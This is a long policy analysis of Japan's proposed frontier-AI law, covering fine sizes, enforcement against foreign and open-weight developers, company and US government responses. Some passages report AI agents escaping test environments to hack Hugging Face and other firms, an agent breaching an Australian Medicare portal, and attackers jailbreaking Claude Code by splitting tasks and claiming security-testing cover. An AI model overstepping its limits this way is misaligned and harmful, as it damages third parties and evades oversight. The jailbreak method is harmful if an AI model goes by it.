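Faisal reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen, which was worth about $628,000 in late November 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, so the fine would equal about 0.00016% of its annual revenue, or about 50 seconds' worth. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would be about $12 billion.

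Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so the table adds two invented companies that sell only AI.

| Company | Annual revenue | ¥100 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn ¥100 million | 3% of revenue | 3% compared with ¥100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | about $400 billion | 0.00016% | 50 seconds | $12 billion | about 19,000 times as much |
| Large AI developer (invented) | $50 billion | 0.0013% | under 7 minutes | $1.5 billion | about 2,400 times as much |
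| AI start-up (invented) | $21 million | 3% | 11 days | $630,000 | about the same |

A fixed fine burdens the smallest companies most. Japan's maximum would equal Europe's percentage-based fine only for a company with revenue of about $21 million, and few frontier developers are that small. For larger ones, the fine would have little financial effect. Officials could issue a new order after a conviction and prosecute again, but ten maximum fines would total only $6.3 million.

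The fine would be least effective when an order is expensive to obey. If Japan told a developer to switch off a feature that earned $10 million a month there, leaving it on for two days would earn the developer enough to pay the fine.

Japan has recently gone beyond fixed fines in other laws. On 10 July 2026, the Diet added an administrative fine system to the personal information law, and the amendments also affect companies outside Japan, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). The smartphone law already has a surcharge based on sales in Japan. An American court still could not enforce a similar surcharge in the AI law, but a developer with large Japanese sales would have more money that Japanese officials could reach and more reason to pay.

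### Pressure outside the fine

A developer that can ignore the fine may still not want the government to publish its name, because its customers would notice. But if the government announced that a model's cybersecurity safeguards were inadequate, criminals would also learn which model to try. Officials would have to leave out the details or wait until the developer had repaired the fault, and by then, naming the developer would do little to speed up the repair.

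A procurement contract can bind a foreign developer because a supplier agrees to the buyer's terms. A ministry could require the developer to report serious incidents within a few days and reserve the right to end the contract if it does not. The government has a reason to write such terms because it has its own AI platform, GENAI. Hogan Lovells expects the platform's rollout to set practical standards for AI controls, including security and auditable logs, and possibly to standardise basic requirements for companies that supply ministries.

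These contracts would mainly protect the government's own use. A clause about ministries' data would not necessarily entitle officials to information about an attack on a private bank. Ministries may also buy a model through a cloud company. The developer is then not a party to the contract, and the cloud company can pass on only the terms it has negotiated with the developer.

Japanese customers could put more pressure on developers, since regulators can reach those customers easily. The bill would not directly create that pressure, because its penalties would not apply to users. A bank, for example, could lawfully keep using a model after its developer had defied an order.

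Other laws could make that choice uncomfortable for the bank. The Banking Act requires banks to make sure contractors do outsourced work properly, and it lets the financial regulator ask those contractors for reports. Since May 2024, the Economic Security Promotion Act has required large banks and other operators of essential infrastructure to submit plans for review before they install certain critical equipment or outsource its maintenance. The government can recommend changes to a plan and then order them. This review might cover an AI model built into a bank's payment system, but probably not a chatbot that helps staff write letters.

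Losing the approval of three large banks could cost Northgate far more than 100 million yen. But this pressure only works on products that regulated companies buy. It has little effect on a cheap subscription that an intruder buys with a stolen card.

The most severe measure would be to exclude a developer from Japan. Press reports on the bill's outline mention no such power, and exclusion would be hard to enforce if the developer resisted. Officials could ask Apple and Google to remove an app from their stores, but businesses often connect to a model over the internet without an app. Blocking that connection raises objections under Japan's constitution, which protects the secrecy of communications. In 2018 the government encouraged internet providers to block three sites that offered pirated manga or anime. Lawyers protested that providers would have to inspect their customers' traffic,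 and an expert panel failed to agree on a blocking law.

Exclusion would also hurt Japan. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, an October 2025 presentation, 鶴岡 (2025) of the economy ministry put the country's digital deficit at 6.7 trillion yen for 2024. This is how much more Japan pays other countries for digital services than it earns from them. Much of it comes from cloud computing, streaming and online advertising, so it does not measure dependence on AI models. 鶴岡 warned that the deficit could grow further if Japan relied entirely on foreign AI suppliers. The figure shows why a ban would be costly, because Japanese companies would need another way to do the work they buy these services for. Banks that use a frontier model to look for weaknesses in their software would lose a defence against the attacks that prompted the law.

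The threat is more believable against a single developer. If Northgate refused to report while its competitors complied, Japanese customers could move to one of them, with some cost and delay. Japan could not sensibly threaten all the leading American developers at once, so its bargaining power depends partly on whether those developers respond to the law in the same way.

If the developer refuses to provide the information, Japan could also ask another government for it. California and the EU have their own rules for frontier developers, and a regulator there may already have a report on the same incident. Such a request would fit the policy Japan announced in June 2026 of cooperating more closely with foreign agencies. But the other government would have to be willing to share the information, and its confidentiality rules would have to allow it.

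### Whether Japanese companies would carry the burden

The worry that unenforceable rules would mainly burden domestic businesses, raised at the working group's first meeting, came up again at the hearing on 11 November. According to 日本時事新聞, SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, argued that if the rules did not reach services provided by foreign companies or from servers abroad, the burden would shift to those taking measures in Japan. The company asked for a system that works the same way wherever the provider is.

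A Japanese developer would have fewer ways to resist than an American one. Its servers, engineers and directors may all be in Tokyo, so an inspection could find nearly everything, and its directors could face arrest. The fixed fine makes the difference larger, because 100 million yen is a serious loss for a Japanese start-up with the revenue in the last row of the table, while its American competitor could treat it as an ordinary expense.

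The summary draft replies that foreign services used in Japan to a certain extent should be covered "as a matter of course". This addresses coverage, but SB Intuitions and the group's own members were worried about enforcement. Two other features of the draft help more, because they limit the duties placed on Japanese companies. The draft would apply only to models able to play a central role in serious harm, so many Japanese developers of smaller or specialised models would have no new duties. It would also generally put the safety duty on the supplier of the underlying model, often an American company, rather than on a Japanese company that builds that model into its product.

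The objection is also weaker than it first appears for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because all three have commercial interests in Japan. Officials can deliver an order there, publish the companies' names and collect a small fine, but they cannot take the information by force, as they can when they inspect a Japanese company. This treatment is unequal, but the fine and the commercial pressure mean that the American companies still have a meaningful obligation.

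Exempting everyone would remove the inequality, but companies would then not report information they otherwise would have. The fairer remedy is stronger enforcement against foreign companies. In *成長戦略の実現に向けたAI時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合, 中室, 芦澤 et al., 2026), seven members of the government's Council for Regulatory Reform called more generally for stronger enforcement of regulation in the AI era to secure fair conditions of competition, along with the budget and staff it would need. For the AI law, that could mean a domestic representative with real responsibilities and a surcharge based on Japanese sales. Without such measures, SB Intuitions has a reasonable complaint.

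### Developers with no office in Japan

The law might also cover the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but Japan would find it harder to enforce against DeepSeek than against OpenAI. If a developer ran its service from China and had no staff or property in Japan, Japanese officials would have nobody to question and no assets to seize. Japan could still issue an order and announce that the developer had disobeyed it. A criminal case might fail at the first step if the court could not deliver the indictment.

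In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February at the privacy regulator's recommendation and resumed them in April after changing its privacy policy. People who already had the app could still use it during the suspension, and the website stayed open.

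The two cases suggest that governments can use app stores to gain some influence over a company that has no local presence but wants ordinary users. Apple and Google do a lot of business in Japan and would probably respond to a lawful request there. Restricting an app would stop few determined attackers, because they can use the website or connect from another country.

A duty to name a representative would be useful mainly against companies that want to stay on good terms with Japan. The Korean AI law applies its duty to a company without an address or office in the country if it meets any one of four conditions, as 이 explains:

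- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea during the last three months of that year
- an earlier administrative fine for one particular kind of breach of the Act

Japan could copy these tests, which would also cover a developer with many users but little income. The Korean fine for failing to name a representative is 20 million won, even for repeated failures. A company that has decided to ignore Korean law can also refuse to pay the fine.

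### Open-weight models

DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, which creates a problem that a Tokyo office would not solve. In the invented case, Northgate could search its records for the intruders' accounts because every request passed through its servers. If the intruders had run a downloaded open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no record of the attack. If the Cabinet Office demanded a report, the developer could answer honestly and completely and still provide almost no information about what had happened.

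An order to improve the safeguards would have just as little effect on copies that people had already downloaded. The developer could release a safer version, but criminals could keep the old one or retrain an open-weight model to answer questions it used to refuse. A recommendation or order would arrive too late to influence anything but the developer's next release.

That suggests the duty should apply before publication, when the developer can still test the model and decide whether to release the weights. The draft does not clearly do this, because it covers those who provide AI services. At the hearing, Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company offers a model. It also wanted safety standards to apply to all providers, regardless of their size, their country or whether they publish their weights, 日本時事新聞 reported. The two requests are hard to reconcile for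 open-weight models, because the most useful safeguards come before release.

Japan could instead regulate companies that run open-weight models for customers in Japan. A cloud company in Osaka can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, and officials can inspect the company. But the rule would burden domestic companies because foreign developers are out of reach, which SB Intuitions wanted to avoid. It also would not cover an intruder who runs a private copy of a model.

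Open weights do have one advantage for the government, which is that Japan AISI can download the model and test it without the developer's permission, including with its safeguards removed. It could then warn banks about the attacks that the model makes easier and help them prepare. To examine a closed model like Northgate's as thoroughly, the institute would need the developer's cooperation. Japan can therefore learn a good deal about what an open-weight model can do without the developer's help, though it will know less about who is using it.

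## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may respond

Japanese officials could do little to force a company in California to hand over information, so a lot would depend on whether the company chose to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a formal chance to comment on 11 November 2026, when the working group heard from six businesses. The Cabinet Office had asked them how they saw the risks of AI, what they were doing about safety, and what laws or guidelines they thought Japan needed, according to 日本時事新聞.

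### What they told the working group

Anthropic Japan called developers' voluntary efforts "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for frontier developers, 日本時事新聞 reported. It said the law should require, among other things, reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation of a model and one report to count in every country. As a step towards this, it proposed counting reports filed under the Hiroshima AI Process towards a company's legal duty to report.

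The Hiroshima AI Process is a voluntary international framework that Japan launched in 2023, when it chaired the G7. Companies that take part publish answers to standard questions about how they manage risk. 工藤, 実積 and 江間 (2026), in *透明性を起点としたAIの適正性確保に向けた提言*, want Japan to encourage more voluntary transparency reports, partly because they think it will be hard to align national laws soon. Publishing such a report could spare a company from describing its safety work again for the Japanese government, but it would not help officials who needed to know how intruders had used a model the week before.

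Google was warier of regulation. It advised against a rigid approach to frontier AI and opposed duties that apply before a company offers a model. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them to fit with existing reports on cyber incidents and to cover only cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan.

If a developer found during testing that its new model could shut down a power grid, under Anthropic's proposal it would probably include the finding in its next six-monthly report. Under Google's, the developer might have nothing to report unless someone later used the model to cause a blackout in Japan.

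Each position also suits the company that took it. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, so a duty to write them would add less work for it than for a competitor that had never done so. Google's request for equal treatment of open-weight models would extend the rules to rivals such as DeepSeek, although Google publishes open-weight models too.

OpenAI's position is harder to establish because the Cabinet Office lists OpenAI Japan's paper as "not public". It lists Sakana AI's paper the same way, so the label alone does not show that OpenAI opposed the plan. The paper may have contained confidential security details.

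In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous AI deployments and impose fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Press reports on the Japanese bill outline mention neither blocking powers nor revenue-based fines. Anthropic could still dispute the bill's details, but it would be in a weak position to call the penalties too harsh.

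The hearing took place sixteen days before the government presented the bill outline, so the companies were responding to the general plan, not to the inspections, fines and prison terms that the press reported later.

### Which requests reappear in the summary draft

A week after the hearing, the working group's summary draft contained several of the things that the companies had asked for.

| Request on 11 November | Summary draft of 18 November |
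|---|---|
| Binding rules only for frontier developers (Anthropic) | Largely: only AI able to play a central role in serious harm |
| Duty to report serious incidents (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Risk report every six months (Anthropic) | No |
| One evaluation and one report for all countries (Anthropic) | Partly: Japan's rules should fit with foreign ones, but the group did not promise to accept foreign reports |
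| Hiroshima AI Process reports count as legal reports (Anthropic) | No |
| No duties before a company offers a model (Google) | Unclear: the duties fall on providers of AI services |
| Reports only after actual serious harm in Japan (Google) | Partly: providers report harm that has occurred, but the government also wants information when harm may be imminent |
| No overlap with existing incident reports (Google) | Yes, in general terms |
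| Same standards for open-weight models (Google) | No specific rule |
| Protection of trade secrets (SB Intuitions) | Yes, in general terms |

The companies may have strengthened the case for some of these points, but they did not introduce them, so the overlap does not prove that they influenced the text. The secretariat's own draft, which it brought to the meeting of 11 November, already included a safety duty and reports to the state. On 28 October, members had asked for clear criteria and effective enforcement against foreign businesses. A Diet committee had told officials in 2025 to respect trade secrets.

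The missing requests matter more for how the law would work. A risk report every six months would have given officials regular information about dangerous abilities before anyone misused them. Without it, they would depend on incident reports and on knowing when to ask for information. Japan alone could not create a report that counts in every country, because other governments would have to accept it.

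### What the companies have done in Europe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

Signatories promise to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time they release it. They also promise to submit a first report on any serious incident within 2 to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. Google has therefore accepted in Europe the sort of pre-release duty it asked Japan to avoid. It did so reluctantly, warning when it signed that requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

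The first serious test of this relationship began in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped a test environment during trials of the models' hacking skills, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). The agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

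In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argued the AI Act did not cover the tests because it exempts research. Both companies replied anyway. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their answers, and Stanciuc wrote that it could open formal investigations that month.

These replies are the best available evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic will answer a foreign authority with enforcement powers, even where they might have a legal argument for refusing. The contents are not public, so the replies may have been incomplete. It is also impossible to tell how much the companies were motivated by goodwill and how much by fear of the AI Act's fines. Japan's reported maximum fine is a tiny fraction of the EU's, so a company that answers the EU within weeks might take longer to answer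 Japan.

The escapes also make the Japanese draft's ambiguity about models under test a practical problem. If one of the four victims had been Japanese, the developer could have raised the European lawyers' objection in Japan.

### A late report in Australia and confidential ones in California

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

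This case is the closest precedent for what worries Japan, because a foreign government learned at least two months late that an American company's AI had entered one of its systems. Under the European code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it learns of its model's involvement. The delay therefore counts against OpenAI only for the time that the company knew about the breach and did not report it.

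Australia had no general AI law comparable to the Japanese proposal, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave under one. But it shows why the definition of a serious incident matters. If an agent entered a Japanese health portal with similarly minor effects, OpenAI might not have to report the incident under the summary draft, which refers to serious harm. Google's proposed wording would probably exclude the incident too.

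California has required incident reports from frontier developers since January 2026. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers deaths and injuries after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent's break-in at a health portal might not qualify if it hurt no one.

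The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many the three companies have filed or how frank they were. The state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

Another part of the Californian law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. A Japanese duty to take "safety measures" could easily lead to similar disputes, and officials would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a developer had complied.

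Most of the evidence on how Google may respond comes from its record on older or voluntary commitments. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused it of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model several weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it had kept its commitments. In 2026, it was among the companies that admitted gaps in their disclosures under Japan's platform law.

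### Existing cooperation with Japan AISI

Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan AISI in October 2025, the same week it opened its Tokyo office. The two agreed to work together on methods for evaluating AI and on following new developments, 日本時事新聞 reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Takaichi and spoke to LDP lawmakers during his visit.

Anthropic and Japanese policymakers stayed in contact after the government became more worried about cyberattacks. On 13 October 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the LDP's new headquarters on AI and digital society how attackers use AI and how the technology might develop. Lawmakers there asked for closer links between the company, Japan AISI and the National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates the government's cyber policy. Their request suggests they did not think the memorandum was enough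 to deal with attacks.

Japan AISI has already tested at least one of Anthropic's models. In an evaluation of how well AI can develop attack code, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 out of 16, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 2.80, according to a headline in 日本時事新聞. The institute may need only an ordinary account to run such a test on a released model.

American officials have obtained access to unreleased models by agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI safety institute examine major new models before and after release. The Japanese memorandum, as Anthropic described it, covers methods and does not provide for early access to particular models. Japan might get more of that access from a better agreement than from the bill.

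### Full compliance

Any forecast must assume that the Diet passes a law close to the bill outline. A company that complied fully with such a law would maintain good safeguards, report serious incidents promptly and answer every demand for information completely.

Much of this would require little change. The three companies already train their models to refuse help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also looks for misuse and acts on it. In mid-September 2025 it noticed attackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities, according to 日本時事新聞.

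Before that, the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the job into small, harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it was helping a legitimate security company test its defences. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. A Japanese official reviewing the case could reasonably conclude either that Anthropic's monitoring had worked or that its safeguards had failed.

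Anthropic's public reports also come much later than its private warnings. Its September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the oldest cases were about nine months old. The report describes a Russian group that used AI to build attack tools, send phishing emails and copy stolen data. The group's targets included maritime agencies in Asia. Under the Japanese bill, Anthropic could not wait for its next public report if such an attack did serious harm in Japan.

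All three companies would probably meet the simple formal duties, such as naming a contact and filing a report after an obvious disaster. They did the equivalent under earlier Japanese laws once officials pressed them. They are less likely to answer every demand fully and promptly, especially in the first years, before there is agreement on what counts as a serious incident or an adequate safeguard. Anthropic has the most to lose from resisting, because it has publicly asked for binding rules.

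### Sending Japan the reports written for others

A company could comply more cheaply by sending Tokyo a translation of a report it has already written for Brussels or California. Anthropic asked for this on 11 November. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly urged California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Californian law later allowed a limited version of this, letting developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state's emergency services office recognises it as equally strict.

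Suppose intruders use an American model to shut down a hospital in Sapporo, and the developer learns of it on 1 March. If the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, the first report is due by 6 March, and sending a copy to Tokyo would take almost no extra work. But the AI Office may have no interest in an attack that affected only Japan, and California would require a report within 15 days only if the incident met its narrow definition. The developer might then have no foreign report to copy, even though Japan wants the law for this kind of case.

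Developers would also write their foreign reports to answer the foreign regulator's questions. Japanese officials might want to know which Japanese organisations the same intruders had tried to attack, but a developer reporting to California would have no reason to name those organisations.

This is still the most likely response to incidents that affect several countries, and the working group would encourage it because it wants Japan's rules to fit with foreign ones. For incidents that affect only Japan, the companies would probably start from the same template and argue about any additional requirements.

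### Bargaining over trade secrets

Besides answering or refusing a demand for information, a company can send a summary, ask officials to narrow the question, or offer to show them a document without leaving a copy.

Google's warning about trade secrets in Europe suggests it would try this. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Japan's drafters have invited some negotiation by promising to take confidential technology into account. Any request from the US government to keep a matter secret would make that negotiation harder.

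The government intends its orders for businesses that refuse to discuss a problem after it occurs, according to a Kyodo report of 11 November relayed by IT之家. This gives companies another reason to keep talking. A developer that attends every meeting and sends a little more information each time has not clearly refused, so officials may hesitate to send its case to prosecutors, even though they might still not know how the attack happened.

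However, trade secrecy is usually a stronger reason to withhold information from competitors and the public than from a government that can store it securely. California's law lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish but requires them to keep the full version for five years. Japan could adopt a similar rule and let a few officials or Japan AISI staff read the full text.

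The companies will almost certainly bargain over secrecy the first time Japan demands something no other government has demanded. In most cases, the bargaining would probably end in a partial answer that both sides can accept rather than a prosecution.

### A later or more limited release in Japan

Companies have held products back from strictly regulated markets before. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU. The following month, Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information about the product, and Google had to delay the European launch until July. In December 2024, OpenAI released Sora, its first public video generator, but not in the EU or Britain. EU users got it less than three months later.

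In Bard's case, the regulator could use the launch date to get answers from Google. Japanese officials would have no comparable opportunity, because the bill outline does not require approval before release. A developer would also gain little by delaying a new model in Japan if its existing service already had enough users to come under the law. Japan was one of the first countries where Google released Bard, with support for Japanese, and it remains a large market that all three companies want.

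Limits on particular functions are more plausible. If the law required providers to verify the identity of users of a model with strong hacking capabilities, as Faisal reports, a developer might offer those functions in Japan only to banks and known security companies until it could check everyone else. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos without any Japanese law requiring it, so it could be hard to tell whether a later restriction was a response to the bill or ordinary caution.

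Ordinary chatbots would probably reach Japan on about the same day as other countries. The most powerful hacking tools might arrive weeks or months later. That delay would hurt Japanese defenders more than criminals, who could use accounts opened abroad.

### Withdrawal

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT from a large market before. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI could not comply immediately, so it blocked access from Italy. It restored access four weeks later, as soon as it had a way to comply, with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for people to opt out of having their data used for training.

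Threats to leave are more common. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Google told the Australian Senate in January 2021 that it would have to shut down its search engine there if a law on paying news publishers passed unchanged. Parliament amended the law, and Google made deals with publishers and kept its search engine in Australia.

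US developers are very unlikely to leave Japan over the bill. The reported fine is too small to drive out a company with large sales there, and leaving would hand its customers to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in Europe even though the possible fines there are thousands of times higher. Withdrawal would become more likely if Japan ordered a developer to do something the developer considered dangerous or illegal at home, such as handing over the weights of an unreleased model. Even then, the developer would probably threaten to leave first, and the government would have to take the threat seriously because Japanese banks use the developer's models to find their own weaknesses.

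## How the US government may respond

A US developer that objects to a Japanese order can complain to the US government, which has far more influence over Japan than any company. No US official appears to have commented publicly on Japan's plan by 5 December 2026. The bill outline was then only eight days old and American trade officials had no bill to analyse, so their silence is weak evidence of their eventual position. The best evidence is how the US government has treated similar foreign rules since 2025 and how its own AI policy changed in 2026.

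### US objections to foreign digital rules since 2025

On 21 February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum on foreign taxes, fines and regulations that affect American companies. In it he promised tariffs or other measures against foreign burdens that are "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property" to the foreign government or its favoured companies. The memorandum mainly concerns digital services taxes and European platform rules, but its wording is broad enough to cover an AI law.

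Canada was the first country to give way. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its digital services tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. On 25 August he threatened every country that had digital taxes, digital services laws or digital markets rules. He wrote on social media that he would impose substantial extra tariffs and restrict exports of American technology and chips unless these countries removed the measures. He also complained that such rules spared China's largest technology companies.

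South Korea faced a more specific demand. Its lawmakers were considering bills to curb the power of large online platforms, and 43 members of the US House of Representatives asked the administration in July 2025 to raise the bills in trade talks. They too argued that the bills would burden American companies and help Chinese ones. The Korean governing party put its main platform-monopoly bill on hold during the talks. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws, including any platform rules, would not discriminate against US companies or put unnecessary barriers in their way. In February 2026 it conditionally allowed Google to export detailed map data, which it had refused to allow in 2016.

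Another Korean dispute, in which a security investigation of one company led to a trade complaint, is closer to what the Japanese bill might cause. In November 2025 Coupang, an American company that runs Korea's largest online shop, disclosed a leak of data from more than 33 million accounts, and Korean authorities investigated. In January 2026 two American investors in Coupang asked the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade policy, to examine whether Korea was treating the company unfairly.

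The most open American objections to Japan's smartphone law came from industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Apple and Google, asked the US Trade Representative to treat the law as a trade barrier. The complaint about unequal treatment had some basis, because the Japan Fair Trade Commission had designated only those two corporate groups. Japan still brought the law fully into force on schedule in December 2025. The law lets Apple and Google justify some restrictions on grounds of security, privacy or child protection, and Apple kept a security check on apps from rival stores. These exceptions may have made the law easier for the US government to accept, but there is no clear evidence that American pressure produced them.

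Japan also conceded less than South Korea in its 2025 trade deal. The joint statement of September 2025 covers tariffs, investment, cars, aircraft and farm goods, but contains no promise about digital rules comparable to the Korean one. These cases suggest that the US government gets the most concessions when it can link the matter to a wider negotiation and acts before a law passes, as it still can with Japan's AI bill.

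In 2026 the US government also tried to influence new AI laws in general. At a meeting of G20 countries, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, presented what he called the Carolina Principles, according to Nová's *USA tlačí na mírnější regulaci AI*. Countries that joined would look first to their existing laws and write new rules only where AI creates situations those laws cannot handle.

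The working group in Tokyo independently decided to leave most AI risks to existing laws and guidelines, so Japanese officials could present the bill as consistent with American advice. US officials might answer that hacking and terrorism are already crimes in Japan, but the laws against them don't require a developer in California to explain how its safeguards failed.

### What the Digital Trade Agreement allows

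The US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement, in force since 1 January 2020, also limits what each country may demand from the other's technology companies. Under Article 17, neither government may require access to a company's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using its software. The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in that code. The agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

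Under an exception in Article 17, a regulator or court may require a company to preserve source code or an algorithm and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. The authority must have safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

The ordinary compulsory report raises the fewest problems. In the hypothetical attack on the Nagoya bank, Northgate could answer the Cabinet Office's questions in words and records without handing over any code. If officials needed the failed filter's code, the exception should apply because they would be investigating a particular attack. The ban might not apply at all, because the reported penalty for refusing is a fine and Northgate could keep selling its model.

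A model evaluation is harder to classify. Japan AISI can test a model without access to source code by sending it prompts through an ordinary account. A more thorough evaluation might need the model's weights, which the 2019 negotiators did not mention. It is not obvious how to classify the weights. Northgate could argue that the weights and code together express an algorithm, while Japan could reply that the weights are closer to data because nobody wrote them as instructions.

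Japan could much more easily defend evaluating one model after a serious incident than requiring every designated developer to hand over code and weights before releasing a model in Japan. The broader requirement would make access to code and weights a condition of sale, without a specific investigation to justify it. The reported bill outline does not require approval before release.

The exception expressly mentions inspections, so an on-site inspection after the Nagoya attack would probably comply, but a routine search of a developer's training code might not if no specific incident or suspicion prompted it. The published proposals still lack rules for storing and sharing sensitive information. Such rules would help Japan meet the treaty's requirement of safeguards and would address the companies' concern about trade secrets.

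Article 8 of the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement bars Japan from treating an American digital product less favourably than a similar product from Japan or a third country. The agreement defines digital products as including computer programs sold and transmitted electronically, and it is unclear whether this covers a chatbot that stays on an American server. But World Trade Organization rules on services impose a comparable duty, so Japan would gain little from disputing the definition.

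The draft uses neutral criteria based on what a model can do and how many people in Japan use it, so an equally capable and popular Japanese model would have the same duties. Most of the companies covered would be American because American companies make most of the leading models. This alone would not prove discrimination, but the law would look more discriminatory if Japan set the user threshold just above the number of users its own largest developer has.

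Faisal lists the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the companies that the law could cover, which would counter Trump's complaint that digital rules spare Chinese companies. But it is harder for Japan to enforce the law against DeepSeek. If Japan fined an American developer while DeepSeek ignored the same demand without consequences, the American company would have a good political argument that it was treated unfairly, even if the law's text treated both alike.

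The agreement also has a broad exception for measures that a country considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. Japan could invoke it for a law against cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism. But Japan would not need it for a report that the treaty already permits, and invoking it would make it harder for Japan to object when other countries used the same exception against Japanese companies.

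The Digital Trade Agreement has no tribunal to decide disputes, so the two governments would have to settle a disagreement by negotiation. Either can leave the agreement on four months' notice. In practice, the agreement would matter mainly under American trade law, where a breach would give the US Trade Representative a stronger case for retaliation.

### Tariffs, export controls and Japan's exposure

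When Trump made his threat in August 2025, he was using a 1977 emergency powers law to raise tariffs on a country within days. On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that this law does not authorise tariffs. The president still has other powers, but they are slower or less suited to a dispute over an AI law.

| Tool | What it allows | Main obstacle in a dispute over Japan's AI law |
|---|---|---|
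| Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | Tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days | Congress wrote it for balance-of-payments problems, and only Congress can extend the period |
| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Tariffs on particular goods, such as cars | The government must find that imports of those goods threaten national security |
| Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 | Tariffs on goods, or fees and limits on services | The government must first investigate, which can take a year |
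| Export controls | A ban on supplying a technology or model abroad | The American supplier loses its customers |

Of the government's options, Section 301 fits best. It allows the US Trade Representative to act against a foreign practice that breaks a trade agreement, or that is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. A company can ask for an investigation, as Coupang's investors did. On the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he planned new Section 301 investigations, whose subjects would include discrimination against American technology companies.

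An investigation does not always change the foreign law. The United States opened one into France's digital services tax in July 2019 and found the tax discriminatory that December. In July 2020 it announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, but suspended them before anyone had to pay. France kept the tax. In 2025, when Trump could threaten much faster and broader tariffs, Canada took only two days to promise to repeal its own tax.

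Japan has more at stake than France had. In 2024 it exported goods worth about 21.3 trillion yen to the United States, roughly a fifth of all its exports, including about 6 trillion yen of cars. The 2025 trade deal lowered the American tariff on Japanese cars from 27.5% to 15%, in return for promises that included $550 billion of Japanese investment in the United States. If the United States restored the old rate and car exports stayed the same, the extra duty would be about 750 billion yen a year, or 7,500 times the fine that Faisal reports. American importers would pay it first, but Japanese carmakers would probably have to cut prices to keep customers.

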